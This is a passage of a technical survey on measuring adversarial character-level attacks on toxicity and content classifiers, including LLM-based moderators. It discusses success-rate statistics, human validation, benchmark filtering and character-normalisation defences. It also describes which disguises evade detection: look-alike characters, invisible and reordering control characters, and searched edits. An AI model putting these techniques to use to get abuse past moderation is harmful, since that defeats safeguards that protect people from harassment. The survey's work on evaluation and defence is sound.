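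A tester who wants the ten-try rate should therefore try each text repeatedly and average the results over texts. A small correction helps here. If c of n tries on a text succeeded, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) estimates the chance of at least one success in k tries as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k tries picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in 20 tries, the estimate for ten tries is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into the simple formula gives 65%, and that method comes out too low on average. Neither formula suits a searched attack, in which each try builds on earlier ones.

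The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues first compared a method that rewrites requests, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each, with one that wraps requests in a fictional story and gets a single response. Rewriting won by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method at most five responses, the story method won by 66% to 16%. They note that rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the cap on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

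They recommend giving the unaltered requests as many tries as the altered ones, since repetition alone can produce successes. In their test of Llama 2, the share of unaltered requests with at least one success rose from none to half when the model answered each one 100 times instead of once. If the classifier is a language model whose verdicts on the same text vary, testers should likewise submit the matched originals as often as the altered texts. Otherwise, misses that would have happened anyway will count as successes for the alteration. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score needs no such repetition, so each new try should use a new alteration.

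### Whether the message survives

A low toxicity score is correct once readers no longer recognise the insult. Deleting one letter can be enough, as when "You moron" becomes "You moon". If such texts counted as successes, the success rate would rise as the alterations became less useful for insulting people.

Studies of attacks that replace whole words show how large this error can be. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the rules of one such attack so that it kept the original meaning and introduced no grammatical errors. Its success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. They also found that this attack had outperformed an older one in earlier work only because its rules were looser. Under the same rules, the older search method did better. Character-level attacks also need a check on meaning, but the size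 of the drop doesn't carry over to them, because character edits less often produce a different word and correct grammar is a poor requirement for online insults.

The best check is to ask people who have not seen the original or the classifier's score. Ye and colleagues instead showed raters each altered comment next to its clean version. Someone who has just read "stupid" can easily read "stupd", so this tests whether the disguise is plausible but not whether a new reader would understand it. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because raters may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), four people rated the readability of altered sentences from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 3. But a readable sentence may no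 longer be an insult, as "You moon" shows, so raters should judge toxicity directly, using the same definition that was used to label the originals.

Raters also disagree about unaltered text, so the check needs unaltered controls. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label film and business reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw five reviews altered by word replacement, shuffled with five unaltered ones, and never both versions of the same review. Recruits from a paid survey platform also had to pass two attention checks. People correctly labelled 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for only about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered reviews. Results varied by attack. For two of the nine attacks, people were right only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected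 from guessing.

For altered insults, a good set of texts would mix toxic and harmless comments, some altered and some not, with each rater seeing only one version of any comment. The harmless ones discourage raters from answering "toxic" every time. They also make agreement between raters easier to interpret. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

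κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 altered comments toxic and agree on 86 of the 100. Two people who each said "toxic" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Most of the agreement comes from the 83 comments that both raters call toxic. At least one rater calls the other 17 harmless, and they agree on just three of these. This check can't reliably identify the spoiled texts, so the tester should clarify the instructions or add raters before using it to exclude any.

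Errors by the judge can also create false differences between success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. Similarly, a judge who recognises insults more easily when they contain dots than when they contain look-alike letters would make dots seem the more effective disguise. Testers should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of alteration.

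### Rules for excluding texts

The tester should write the exclusion rules before seeing the classifier's scores on the altered texts. A typical rule keeps a text if at least two of three blind raters call it toxic. The tester must also decide what happens to the texts that fail. Suppose the classifier misses 27 of 90 altered comments, a raw rate of 30%. Raters find that 6 of the 27 missed comments and 4 of the 63 flagged comments are no longer toxic.

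- Counting the spoiled comments as failed attacks gives 21 out of 90, or 23%. This estimates how often an attempt to disguise a detected insult produces an insult that gets through.
- Removing all ten spoiled comments gives 21 out of 80, or 26%. This estimates how often the classifier misses altered comments that are still toxic.
- Checking only the misses and removing the six spoiled ones gives 21 out of 84, or 25%. This mixes the two quantities and estimates neither.

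A tester with little money for raters can choose the 23% measure, since it requires ratings only for the texts the classifier missed. The raters still need to see some detected texts, or they could infer that the classifier had missed everything they were shown.

Excluding comments can also change the mix of alterations. Ye and colleagues started with 2,120 altered comments and kept 1,707 after dropping tasks in which raters failed to point out the altered word. Raters approved 1,339 of those. They rejected more than 30% of the comments with missing letters or special characters, but only 11% of those with capital letters that spelled out a second word. If one kind of alteration fools classifiers more often but passes the raters' check less often, the overall success rate will depend on how many comments of each kind remain. A study should therefore report exclusions and success rates for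 each kind.

### How TaeBench filtered machine-made examples

Human ratings are too expensive for hundreds of thousands of texts, so Zhu and colleagues built TaeBench mainly with automatic filters. They ran 25 attack procedures, some that edit characters and some that replace words, against three toxicity classifiers of their own. This produced 936,742 altered texts that fooled one of the three. The filters then removed exact duplicates, texts with grammatical errors, and texts that seemed unnatural or no longer toxic. At each stage, people rated a random sample of 200 texts.

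| Stage | Texts left | Rated toxic | Rated natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered texts | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar filter | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters rejected 72% of the texts, but about half of all the texts were duplicates. They rejected 44% of the distinct texts. The share that people rated toxic rose by 5.6 percentage points from start to finish. With samples of 200, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 0 to 11 points.

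The toxicity filter also removed many texts that were still toxic. It removed about 137,000 texts, but the human ratings imply that there were only about 48,000 non-toxic texts to remove, and that some 15,000 of those stayed in. By this estimate, roughly three-quarters of the removed texts were still toxic. One reason may be that the filter kept a text only if two toxicity classifiers both labelled it toxic, so a disguise that worked on either classifier removed the text from the benchmark. Filtering of this kind can therefore make a benchmark easier by discarding the most effective disguises.

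The naturalness filter is also a poor fit for studies of altered characters because, under the guidelines, raters were to consider whether the author had "replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning", which is the behaviour being studied.

Zhu and colleagues report success rates only for the filtered texts, so the effect of filtering on those rates is unclear. They did test how filtering affects training. DistilBERT, a small classifier, initially missed 75% of TaeBench's test texts. It missed 16.6% after extra training on unfiltered examples and 14.6% after training on the same number of filtered ones. For Detoxify, another classifier, the unfiltered examples worked very slightly better (22.9% missed, against 23.3%). Imperfect examples seem to do little harm in training, where they are a minority among useful ones. They matter more in measurement, because every non-toxic text that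 the classifier correctly passes adds to the attack's apparent success rate.

### Altered harmless texts

A classifier that flagged every misspelled comment would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would also flag harmless comments that contain typos. To detect this, a tester should apply the same alterations, to the same extent, to a sample of harmless comments and compare the share flagged before and after. If the share rises, the classifier is reacting partly to the alterations themselves.

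Zhu and colleagues also included altered harmless texts in their benchmark. NeMo Guardrails, a moderation system that they ran with an OpenAI language model, missed only 9% of the altered toxic texts from the larger of their two sources but flagged 60% of the altered harmless ones. On texts from the same source, Llama Guard missed 77% and flagged 3%. By attack success rate alone, NeMo Guardrails looks far better, but much of its advantage may come from flagging more text of every kind. These false-alarm rates are higher than ordinary misspellings would cause, because the researchers searched for alterations that made their own classifiers flag harmless text. Random alterations would give a better estimate of how often ordinary users' harmless texts would be flagged.

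The same control is important when testing a defence. The extra training on filtered toxic examples cut DistilBERT's misses from 75% to 14.6%, but it also raised false alarms on altered harmless texts from 56% to 75%. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on a balanced mix of altered toxic and altered harmless texts, it missed 16.3% and its false alarms fell to 53%.

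## How success changes as more characters are altered

An attack success rate applies only to the amount of alteration at which it was measured. To see how the rate grows with more alteration, a tester alters the same texts by several preset amounts, scores every version with the classifier and plots the results as a success curve. The curve's shape depends on the unit used to measure alteration and on which words the tester alters.

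### Units of extent

If a tester changes "What a stupid idea, you moron" to "What a st.upid idea, you mroon", the size of the change depends on the unit used to measure it.

| Unit | Extent | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 2 | One inserted full stop and one swap |
| Edit distance | 3 | The insertion counts once and the swap twice |
| Share of characters | 10% | Edit distance divided by the original's 29 characters |
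| Share of words | 33% | Two words out of six |
| Growth in tokens | 50% | From 8 tokens to 12 |

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Swapping two characters counts as two edits because a swap is not one of these operations. The token count depends on the tokenizer, and the figure here assumes one that encodes "stupid" as one token, "st.upid" as four, "moron" as two and "mroon" as three.

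The number of edits is a fair measure of the writer's effort, and the share of words altered reflects how much a reader has to decipher. Growth in the number of tokens is closer to what the model receives. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) found that this growth closely tracked the drop in correct answers from a model that reads a text and picks one of several named options, which is a different task from scoring toxicity. Across 16 character alterations, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.95. Two of the alterations each affected 30% of the characters. Replacing those characters with Greek look-alikes reduced the number of correct answers from one version of the model by 12%, while inserting a kind of invisible character after them reduced it by 54%.

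It helps to report edit distance both as a count and as a percentage of the text. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) gives both for attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. One attack had an average edit distance of 5.33, or 1.32% of the text, and another had 19.98, or 4.98%. These figures imply texts of about 400 characters. Twenty edits alter a text of that length only slightly, but they would amount to more than two-thirds of the length of the sentence about the stupid idea.

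The same setting can also produce very different amounts of change, as Eger and Benz point out about their probability p. When they cut off last letters, p is only the share of words they alter, so the number of edits grows in proportion to p. When they insert symbols, p is both the share of words they alter and the chance of a symbol between two adjacent letters, so the number grows with p². In a comment of 20 five-letter words, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the expected number of cut letters from 4 to 16 and the expected number of inserted symbols from about 3 to 51.

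### Why place belongs with amount

One edit changes 11% of the characters in "You moron" but only 0.25% of those in a 400-character comment that contains the same insult once. An edit at a random position has a 56% chance of hitting "moron" in the short comment and about a 1% chance in the long one. A plot of success rate against the number of edits therefore mixes the effect of the edits with the effect of comment length.

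Fixing the share of characters removes much of this problem. If a program alters each character with probability p, the chance that it alters at least one letter of a word with L letters is

1 − (1 − p)^L

whatever the length of the comment. The table applies this to a comment with one five-letter insult and to a comment with three.

| Alteration rate | The only insult changes | All three insults change |
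|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 1% |
| 10% | 41% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 30% |
| 30% | 83% | 58% |
| 50% | 97% | 91% |

These columns would be the success curves for attacks on a classifier if it missed a comment exactly when every insult in it had changed. The curve for one insult rises steeply and then flattens, while the curve for three rises slowly at first and then faster. Longer insults are also more likely to change. At a rate of 10%, the chance is 27% for a three-letter word and 72% for a twelve-letter word.

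In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested an early version of Perspective on 24 comments from its website with toxicity scores above 0.6. They altered only the toxic words, making 1,000 versions of each comment at a rate of 50% and another 1,000 at 99%. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 comments at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one. Perspective recognised fewer versions as toxic when the toxic words were longer or more numerous.

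The finding about numerous toxic words seems to contradict the table, in which extra insults make attacks harder, but the two define success differently. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano counted an altered comment as recognised if it scored at least as high as the original, so damaging any one word could be enough for the attack to succeed. When an attack must instead push the score below a threshold, a single intact insult may keep the comment above it.

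Their experiment also shows why testers should record the changes a program made as well as the rate they set. The program could replace the letters in "moron" only with the same letters in upper or lower case, so some versions differed only in capitalisation, as in "mORoN". Perspective still recognised a number of these, probably because it ignored capitalisation, so the effective alteration was close to zero despite a nominal rate of 50%.

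### Ranking quality and missed comments

Early results on preset alteration can look contradictory. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) tested a program that replaces each character with a look-alike with probability p, without consulting the model. On a public collection of toxic and harmless comments, the classifier's AUC, a measure of ranking quality, fell by 30% only when p reached 0.9. The paper also measured each comment's toxicity level, the sum of the model's probabilities for six kinds of toxicity. Even at p = 0.1, this level fell for 24.1% of the toxic comments, but it rose for only 3.2% of the non-toxic ones.

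These figures measure different things at different amounts of alteration. The 24.1% includes any fall in the toxicity level, however small, whereas AUC falls only if some toxic comments no longer outscore harmless ones. Suppose 100 toxic comments all outscore every harmless comment, so that AUC is 100%. If 24 of them drop just below the highest-scoring 2% of harmless comments, AUC falls by only 0.24 × 0.02, to about 99.5%, but a site whose threshold lies between their old and new scores would miss all 24.

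A percentage fall in AUC can also understate the damage, because random ranking already gives an AUC of 50%. If a classifier starts at 97%, a 30% relative fall takes it to 68%, which is more than 60% of the way to random ranking.

Neither of these results is an attack success rate, because neither involves a threshold. Kurita and colleagues report both ranking quality (AUC) and recall, the share of toxic comments detected, for the same altered texts. When they disguised words from their toxic vocabulary, a BERT classifier's AUC fell by 6.4%, from 0.974 to 0.911, while its recall fell by 33.4%, from 0.914 to 0.608. A site operator who saw only the AUC would badly underestimate how many toxic comments get through.

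People coped with the look-alikes much better than the models did. Eger and colleagues asked six annotators to type out the original sentences behind altered ones. At p = 0.8, the annotators still recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever set of look-alikes the program used. When the program only added accents, they restored 75% of the sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, where they made ordinary copying mistakes. The models' performance fell about as much with accents as with a more varied set of look-alikes that people found harder to read. Because the annotators were copying ordinary sentences, the test is evidence that people can read altered text, but it doesn't measure whether they would judge altered abuse to be toxic.

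Eger and colleagues also looked at where the alterations fell. In one comment with a toxicity level of 3.26, altering the neutral word "he" left the level at 3.39, while altering the insult cut it to 0.48. The two versions used different sets of look-alikes, so the comparison is only illustrative. Eger and colleagues also report that 55% of successful alterations changed a word from a list of 20 offensive terms, but they do not give the corresponding figure for failed alterations. At p = 0.1, any given five-letter word has a 41% chance of being changed, so without that figure the 55% could reflect either a strong or a weak effect of which words are altered.

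### What happens at low rates

Few writers would change 90% of their characters, so the left end of the curve matters most in practice. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusager and Saguer (2026) tested this range by altering 5%, 10% and 15% of the characters in 3,000 tweets. Tweets in their full collection average about 147 characters, so 15% of an average tweet is roughly 22 characters. The table gives the accuracy of their baseline model, a version of the language model RoBERTa.

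| Characters altered | Deletion | Substitution | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 15% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

Accuracy falls by more with each step. Deleting the first 5% of characters lowered it by 5.0 percentage points, the next 5% by 7.0 and the third by 8.8. Substitution and insertion follow the same pattern, with no sign of levelling off by 15%. Abusager and Saguer's own model, which adds structured information about the targets of hate speech, was 1 to 4 points more accurate than the baseline at every rate, but its losses also grew with each step.

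Deleting 10% of the characters lowered accuracy far more than deleting 10% of the words, which left it at 94.2%. The number of words affected explains much of the difference. Deleting 10% of characters at random damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of the words leaves the rest intact.

Every tweet in the test was hateful, and the model's task was to sort it by target (age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else). A mistake meant naming the wrong target, not calling a hateful tweet harmless, so these accuracies don't directly measure missed abuse. The starting accuracy of 97.5% may also be too high, since the same kind of model reached only 95.0% in the main evaluation on tweets held out from training. The 3,000 tweets may have included some that the model had trained on, in which case the losses might be different on new text.

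### Possible shapes of the curve

The success rate is likely to rise steeply with the first few altered characters if comments contain one decisive word and the classifier handles even a slight misspelling of it badly. The rate can also stay low up to a threshold and then rise quickly if the classifier tolerates one damaged letter per word but not three, or if a comment contains several insults that all have to change.

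An apparent threshold can also come from the unit used to measure how much the text was altered. Eger and Benz altered toxic comments with attack strength, p, set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Inserted symbols did relatively little harm at the two lower settings, but at 0.8 they cut RoBERTa's AUC by 30 points relative to its score on unaltered text. Natural misspellings did steadily more damage as p rose. The late jump for symbols occurs partly because the number of inserted symbols grows with p². When Eger and Benz pooled the different attacks and plotted performance against edit distance, the relationship was roughly linear.

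Besides making words harder to recognise, heavy insertion can cause the end of a comment to be cut off before it reaches the model. Eger and Benz note that inserted symbols and look-alikes make RoBERTa's tokenizer produce more tokens, which may push the text past the model's maximum input length. If the insult comes at the end, attack success may jump at the alteration rate where the cut first reaches it.

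Attack success sometimes stops rising as more characters are altered. In Eger and Benz's test, cutting the last letter of words did no further harm to toxicity classification after p = 0.5. Creanga and Dinu (2026) provide a clearer example from a different task, detecting text written by a language model. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, they replaced characters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets and counted how many machine-written texts their detector then missed.

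| Substitution rate | Average characters replaced | Texts missed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.58 |

The average score almost equals the share of texts that the detector still caught, as would happen if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. The plateau therefore probably reflects two groups of texts, one that evades the detector after modest alteration and one that the detector catches however many characters are changed. If so, further attempts on a text from the second group would help an attacker very little. The 41% figure is specific to this detector and collection, and there is no reason to expect a toxicity classifier to level off at the same point.

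Testing only a narrow range of rates can be misleading. In this example, a tester who used only 20% and 30% would conclude that the amount of alteration made no difference, while one who extended a line through the results at 5% and 10% would predict that the detector misses an impossible 108% of texts at a rate of 30%. A sensible set of rates includes zero, several small values and at least two large ones.

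Success can also fall as more characters are altered. One reason is that some automatic repairs apply only to severe changes. In the tests by Kurita and colleagues, for example, shortening long runs of a letter would repair "idiiiiot" but not "idiiot". Another is that a classifier may treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse, and so flag heavily altered text of any kind.

The success rate can also start to fall as more characters are altered if it counts only texts that readers still recognise as abusive. Suppose a classifier misses 40%, 70% and 90% of abusive comments at three increasing rates of alteration, while people still recognise the abuse in 98%, 80% and 40% of them. If evading the classifier and remaining recognisable are independent, the attack succeeds on 39%, 56% and 36% of comments, so the middle rate is the most effective. To find such a peak, testers need to have people read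 samples at every rate, because recognition at the lowest rate is a poor predictor of recognition at the highest.

For all of these curves, the experimenter set the amount of alteration in advance. A search-based attack with a limit on edits produces a different curve, because the search determines where the edits go and when they stop.

### Altering the decisive words or the rest

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence, from Chinese text, about how the location of alterations affects success. For *SinoGlyphBench*, they collected 980 harmful and harmless items and marked the words that decide each item's label, such as an insult or the name of the group attacked. They then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both. One kind of alteration splits a character into its visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other replaces the parts with look-alikes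 from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ.

Twelve language models available by mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, labelled each version as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. All of them received the items as text, and those that accept images also received them as pictures of text. Each of the 176,916 paired evaluations compares a model's answer on an altered item with its answer on the matched original under the same conditions. The main measure is the share of correct decisions on the originals that stayed correct on the altered items.

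| Words altered | Correct decisions retained | 95% confidence interval | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 77.3% | 75.5% to 79.1% | 4.4 |
| Rest of the text only | 81.6% | 79.9% to 83.1% | 2.1 |
| Both | 68.3% | 66.0% to 70.4% | 8.5 |

Wang and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the source items, keeping all results from one item together, which allows for clustering.

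Where the characters were altered clearly mattered, but less than the contrast between "he" and an insult might suggest. Altering only the rest of the text still reversed 18.4% of the models' correct decisions. Some of this loss is probably due to general instability. The models were right on about half of the originals and lost 24.3% of those decisions overall, which is about 12% of all their answers. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, so about 7% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. One would expect changes in both directions if some answers were close calls that any alteration could reverse.

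Subtracting the retention figures from 100% does not give attack success rates, because the figures include harmless items and count a change from "hostile" to "abusive" as a loss, although a site would remove the comment either way. The share of harmful items that a model treated as not requiring action is a more relevant measure. It rose by 6.1 percentage points overall (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3), and by 12.5 points when both the decisive words and the rest of the text were altered. The three conditions are equally large, so the increases from altering only the decisive words and only the rest must add up to about 5.8 points. Altering both raised the share by roughly twice that sum, probably because a model can use intact context to decipher a damaged insult and relies less on context when the insult is intact.

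False alarms also rose, by 4.7 points. The increase was similar whether the changes were in the decisive words (5.1 points) or in the other words (4.8 points).

Altering the decisive words could have lowered accuracy more than altering the rest simply because they contained more characters that the program could alter, and so received more changes. Wang and colleagues limited this imbalance in the full set and removed it in a stricter panel of 157 items, where both parts had equal numbers of alterable characters. They also adjusted for density, the share of characters that changed, using 124 matched pairs of test conditions. Altering the decisive words lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more than altering the rest before the adjustment (interval 1.6 to 2.5) and by 1.8 points more after it (1.1 to 2.4). The densities already differed by only 0.1 points on average, so the adjustment had little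 to correct. It rules out unequal density as the explanation but does not measure how much extra changes lower accuracy.

Results also varied widely around the average, by model and by kind of alteration. In the stricter panel, with text input and a plain prompt, 10 of the 12 models retained fewer correct decisions when look-alikes from other scripts were placed in the decisive words than when they were placed in the rest of the text. GPT-5.5, for example, retained 76.6% with the decisive words altered and 85.6% with the rest altered. When Wang and colleagues split characters into their parts instead, seven of the 12 models did slightly worse with the rest altered. Each percentage is based on only about 100 correct decisions, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. The differences in robustness between models were much larger. With look-alikes throughout the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview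 retained 91.5% of its correct decisions and Intern-S1-Pro retained 43.3%.

The effect also depends on whether the model receives text or images. With everything altered, look-alikes did more damage than split characters in text (66.7% retained, against 77.8%) but less in images (74.1%, against 70.2%), where only a look-alike's shape matters.

To check legibility, Wang and colleagues had two people identify the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, without any surrounding text. They got 99.13% right. Accuracy was 100% for characters from other scripts and 99.08% for split characters, which implies that only about 30 of the 572 forms used other scripts. That is a small sample for a kind of alteration that makes up half of the evaluations. The test also doesn't show whether people agree on how to judge a whole message. When two people labelled the 980 items, their agreement before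 resolving differences was only 0.33 (kappa), so the "correct" label was often open to dispute.

### Separating amount from place

When characters are altered at random, a higher alteration rate also makes it more likely that the decisive word is hit. Suppose a classifier misses 80% of comments whose one five-letter insult has been altered and 5% of comments whose insult is intact, and the number of changes makes no other difference. The attack success rate is then 22% at an alteration rate of 5%, 36% at 10%, 55% at 20% and 78% at 50%. All of this increase comes from hitting the insult more often, even though the curve looks like a strong effect of the number of changes.

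A tester can use existing results to check whether success depends only on changes to the insult, by counting the edits inside and outside it in every altered text. If it does, texts with the same number of edits inside the insult should have similar success rates, whatever the overall share of characters altered. Recording only whether the insult was altered would be too crude, because altering a larger share of characters also puts more edits into each altered insult.

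A designed experiment can better separate the effect of where edits fall from the effect of how many there are. For every source text, the tester could prepare nine versions, combining zero, one or two edits in the insult with zero, four or 16 edits elsewhere. If the success rate jumps with the first edit to the insult and stays level as edits are added elsewhere, location is responsible. If 16 edits elsewhere make the classifier miss texts whose insult is intact, the number of edits has its own effect, perhaps because the classifier relies on context.

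Each heavier version of a text should keep all the edits from the lighter ones, so the version with 16 outside edits includes the same four as the lighter version. Otherwise, a lucky choice of positions can look like an effect of the number of edits. The tester also needs to try several random sets of positions per text, use the same kind of edit throughout, and keep all versions of a text together in the analysis. Very short comments may not have room for 16 outside edits. Dropping them from only the heaviest condition would change the mix of texts along the curve, so the tester should either exclude them from every condition or test them as a separate group with fewer edits.

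Wang and colleagues varied the location of their changes in this way, but not the number. Their program altered every suitable character in the chosen part of the text, so altering both parts took about twice as many changes as altering one. The large effect of altering both could come from the greater number of changes or from leaving neither part intact. A fourth version, with as many changes as the decisive-words version but spread across both parts, would help distinguish these explanations.

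The experiment also depends on marking the decisive words correctly. People can mark them before any scoring, and they tend to agree fairly well. In *SinoGlyphBench*, two annotators' markings of 100 sampled items overlapped with an F1 score of 0.88. But a classifier may rely on a word that people consider unimportant. The tester could instead find influential words from the classifier's scores, as a searched attack does, but the result would no longer estimate the effect of alterations made without access to those scores.

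### Restoring characters before scoring

A program can undo some alterations before the classifier receives the text. Eger and colleagues replaced each non-standard character with the standard one it most resembled. When the only alterations were added accents, this returned performance almost to its original level at every value of p. It worked less well against the more varied look-alikes. In one example, replacement raised the toxicity level of an altered comment from 0.82 to only 1.69, while the unaltered comment scored 3.57 after the same step. Replacement also slightly reduced performance on unaltered text, some of which contained legitimate foreign characters.

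The miss rate depends heavily on how the altered text is restored. Creanga and Dinu tested two methods on machine-written texts with 20% of the characters replaced. NFKC, a standard procedure that merges variant forms of the same character, left the miss rate at 41% because it does not convert look-alikes from one alphabet to another. A table that maps common look-alikes to Latin letters cut the miss rate to 2%. If a report describes a system only as one that "normalises Unicode", readers can't tell which of these methods it uses.

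A table of characters cannot repair swapped or missing letters. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano used a filter that searches for approximate matches to a list of toxic words and replaces each match with the normal spelling. At an alteration rate of 50%, the filter brought the average score to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments. At 99%, it did so for 20. In the worst case, the score stayed 0.26 below the original. These results are optimistic because the researchers built the list by scoring every word in the same 24 comments, so it already contained every insult in the test.

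Khan and P measured how much such advance knowledge helps. They wrote one clean-up program using only some kinds of character alteration and froze its code before testing it on others. On the new kinds, their decision model lost 34.9% of its right answers without the program and 23.7% with it. A second program, written with the new kinds in mind, reduced the loss to 1.5%. A success curve measured with restoration switched on should therefore include some alterations that the restoration program's designers did not plan for.

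It should also include harmless text in other languages. A program that turned every Cyrillic look-alike into a Latin letter would corrupt ordinary Russian comments. Khan and P's first program avoids this by converting Cyrillic letters only in words that are otherwise Latin.

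## Success rates when the attack searches for the best change

In a searched attack, a program chooses edits by checking how the classifier responds to them. Searched attacks succeed far more often than the same amount of random editing, but their success rate depends on the quality of the search as well as on the classifier. The tester sets only the maximum number of edits, and the search determines how many each text receives.

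### How a search works

Most published searches rank the words by influence, as DeepWordBug does, and start with the most influential. The program tries the permitted changes to that word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the text still scores at or above the threshold, the program moves to the next word. It stops when the classifier misses the text. If it uses up the edit budget first, it stops and the attack has failed on that text.

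*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) refines the search for long comments by scoring each sentence separately and starting with those the classifier rates most toxic. It also uses a language model to compare the altered text's meaning with the original's, and stops if the similarity falls below 0.8.

A search succeeds more often than random alteration because it finds the word that matters and can try several changes to it. Suppose a 55-word comment contains one insult, 30% of the insult's possible misspellings make the classifier miss the comment, and changes to other words have no effect. Altering 10% of the words at random hits the insult about 10% of the time, so it succeeds on about 3% of such comments. A search that finds the insult and tries ten independent misspellings succeeds on 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of them and alters only one word.

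Attacks that search for the best change can succeed far more often than random changes. Li and colleagues trained three toxicity classifiers and attacked them with full access to the models. Altering 10% of the words at random changed the predicted label of 0.5% to 1.4% of texts. TextBugger, which searches for the best change, changed the label of 82.5% to 94.8% of texts while altering a similar share of words (9.5% to 10.8% on average).

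In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) counted how many characters they had to replace before their own classifier missed a toxic comment. Random replacement took an average of 56.0 edits, while their most thorough search took 3.2. They also tried replacing characters where the model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of a text) was highest, choosing the new characters at random. This took 70.6 edits, so attention was a poor guide to where an edit would help.

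*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares random and searched changes against Perspective. Its attack, ANTHRO, chooses from more than 600,000 altered spellings that people have used online. Inserting these spellings at random into half of each sentence lowered Perspective's detection rate on toxic texts from 95% to 82%, while a searched version lowered it to 12%. (The paper calls this measure precision, but since all 200 texts were toxic, it is presumably the share detected.) The corresponding attack success rates are about 14% for the random version and 87% for the searched one. Part of this difference may come from the searched version's wider choice of edits, since it could also use TextBugger's changes.

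### Detection at budgets from zero to five

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) ran a search at several fixed budgets, which gives a curve of success rate against budget instead of a single rate. They studied four classes of alterations that readers cannot see: invisible characters, look-alikes, control characters that reorder the displayed letters, and control characters that delete a neighbouring character from the display.

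The experiment attacked an open-source classifier published by IBM, using 250 sentences labelled toxic from a collection of Wikipedia comments. The search ran separately for each class of change at every budget from zero to five. A repeat on Perspective used only 50 sentences, so its estimate is less precise. Each search started with 32 random sets of edits, combined them to make new ones and kept any that did better, for up to ten rounds, so it scored roughly 350 versions of a text at each budget. It had access to the classifier's scores but not its internals.

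Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the IBM model's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it at any budget, and Boucher and colleagues say this is probably because its tokenizer discards them. Averaging the four classes would have hidden this difference. For the other three classes, the damage grew with the budget on both classifiers.

The same budget allows more character changes in some classes than in others. Boucher and colleagues count one injected sequence as one unit, but a look-alike changes one character, a deletion inserts two and a reordering inserts ten, so a budget of five allows five, ten and 50 characters respectively. They also measure the share of all toxic sentences that the model classifies correctly. To get an attack success rate from this, a tester has to leave out the sentences that the model already missed at a budget of zero.

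Boucher and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since a longer search would probably find more effective edits. They also tested the attack on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With up to five edits, the search succeeded up to 80.0% of the time using the model's scores and up to 79.6% using only the chosen label. Without scores, the search cannot distinguish a near miss from a useless edit, so it is close to sampling versions at random. The similar success rates suggest that most of the success came from trying hundreds of versions, and that hiding a classifier's scores may offer little protection if attackers can submit that many.

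### Four attacks compared

Gil and colleagues ran their search on their own classifier, using its gradients, rather than on Perspective, the classifier they meant to fool. They then trained a neural network to imitate the search's choices, a process called distillation. The network altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored them below 0.5. When they then submitted the altered comments to Perspective, the average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67.

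ToxicTrap, by Bespalov and colleagues, runs its search directly on the target classifier and can use misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms. The table compares one main result from each of the four attacks. The first two change only spelling, while the other two can also replace whole words.

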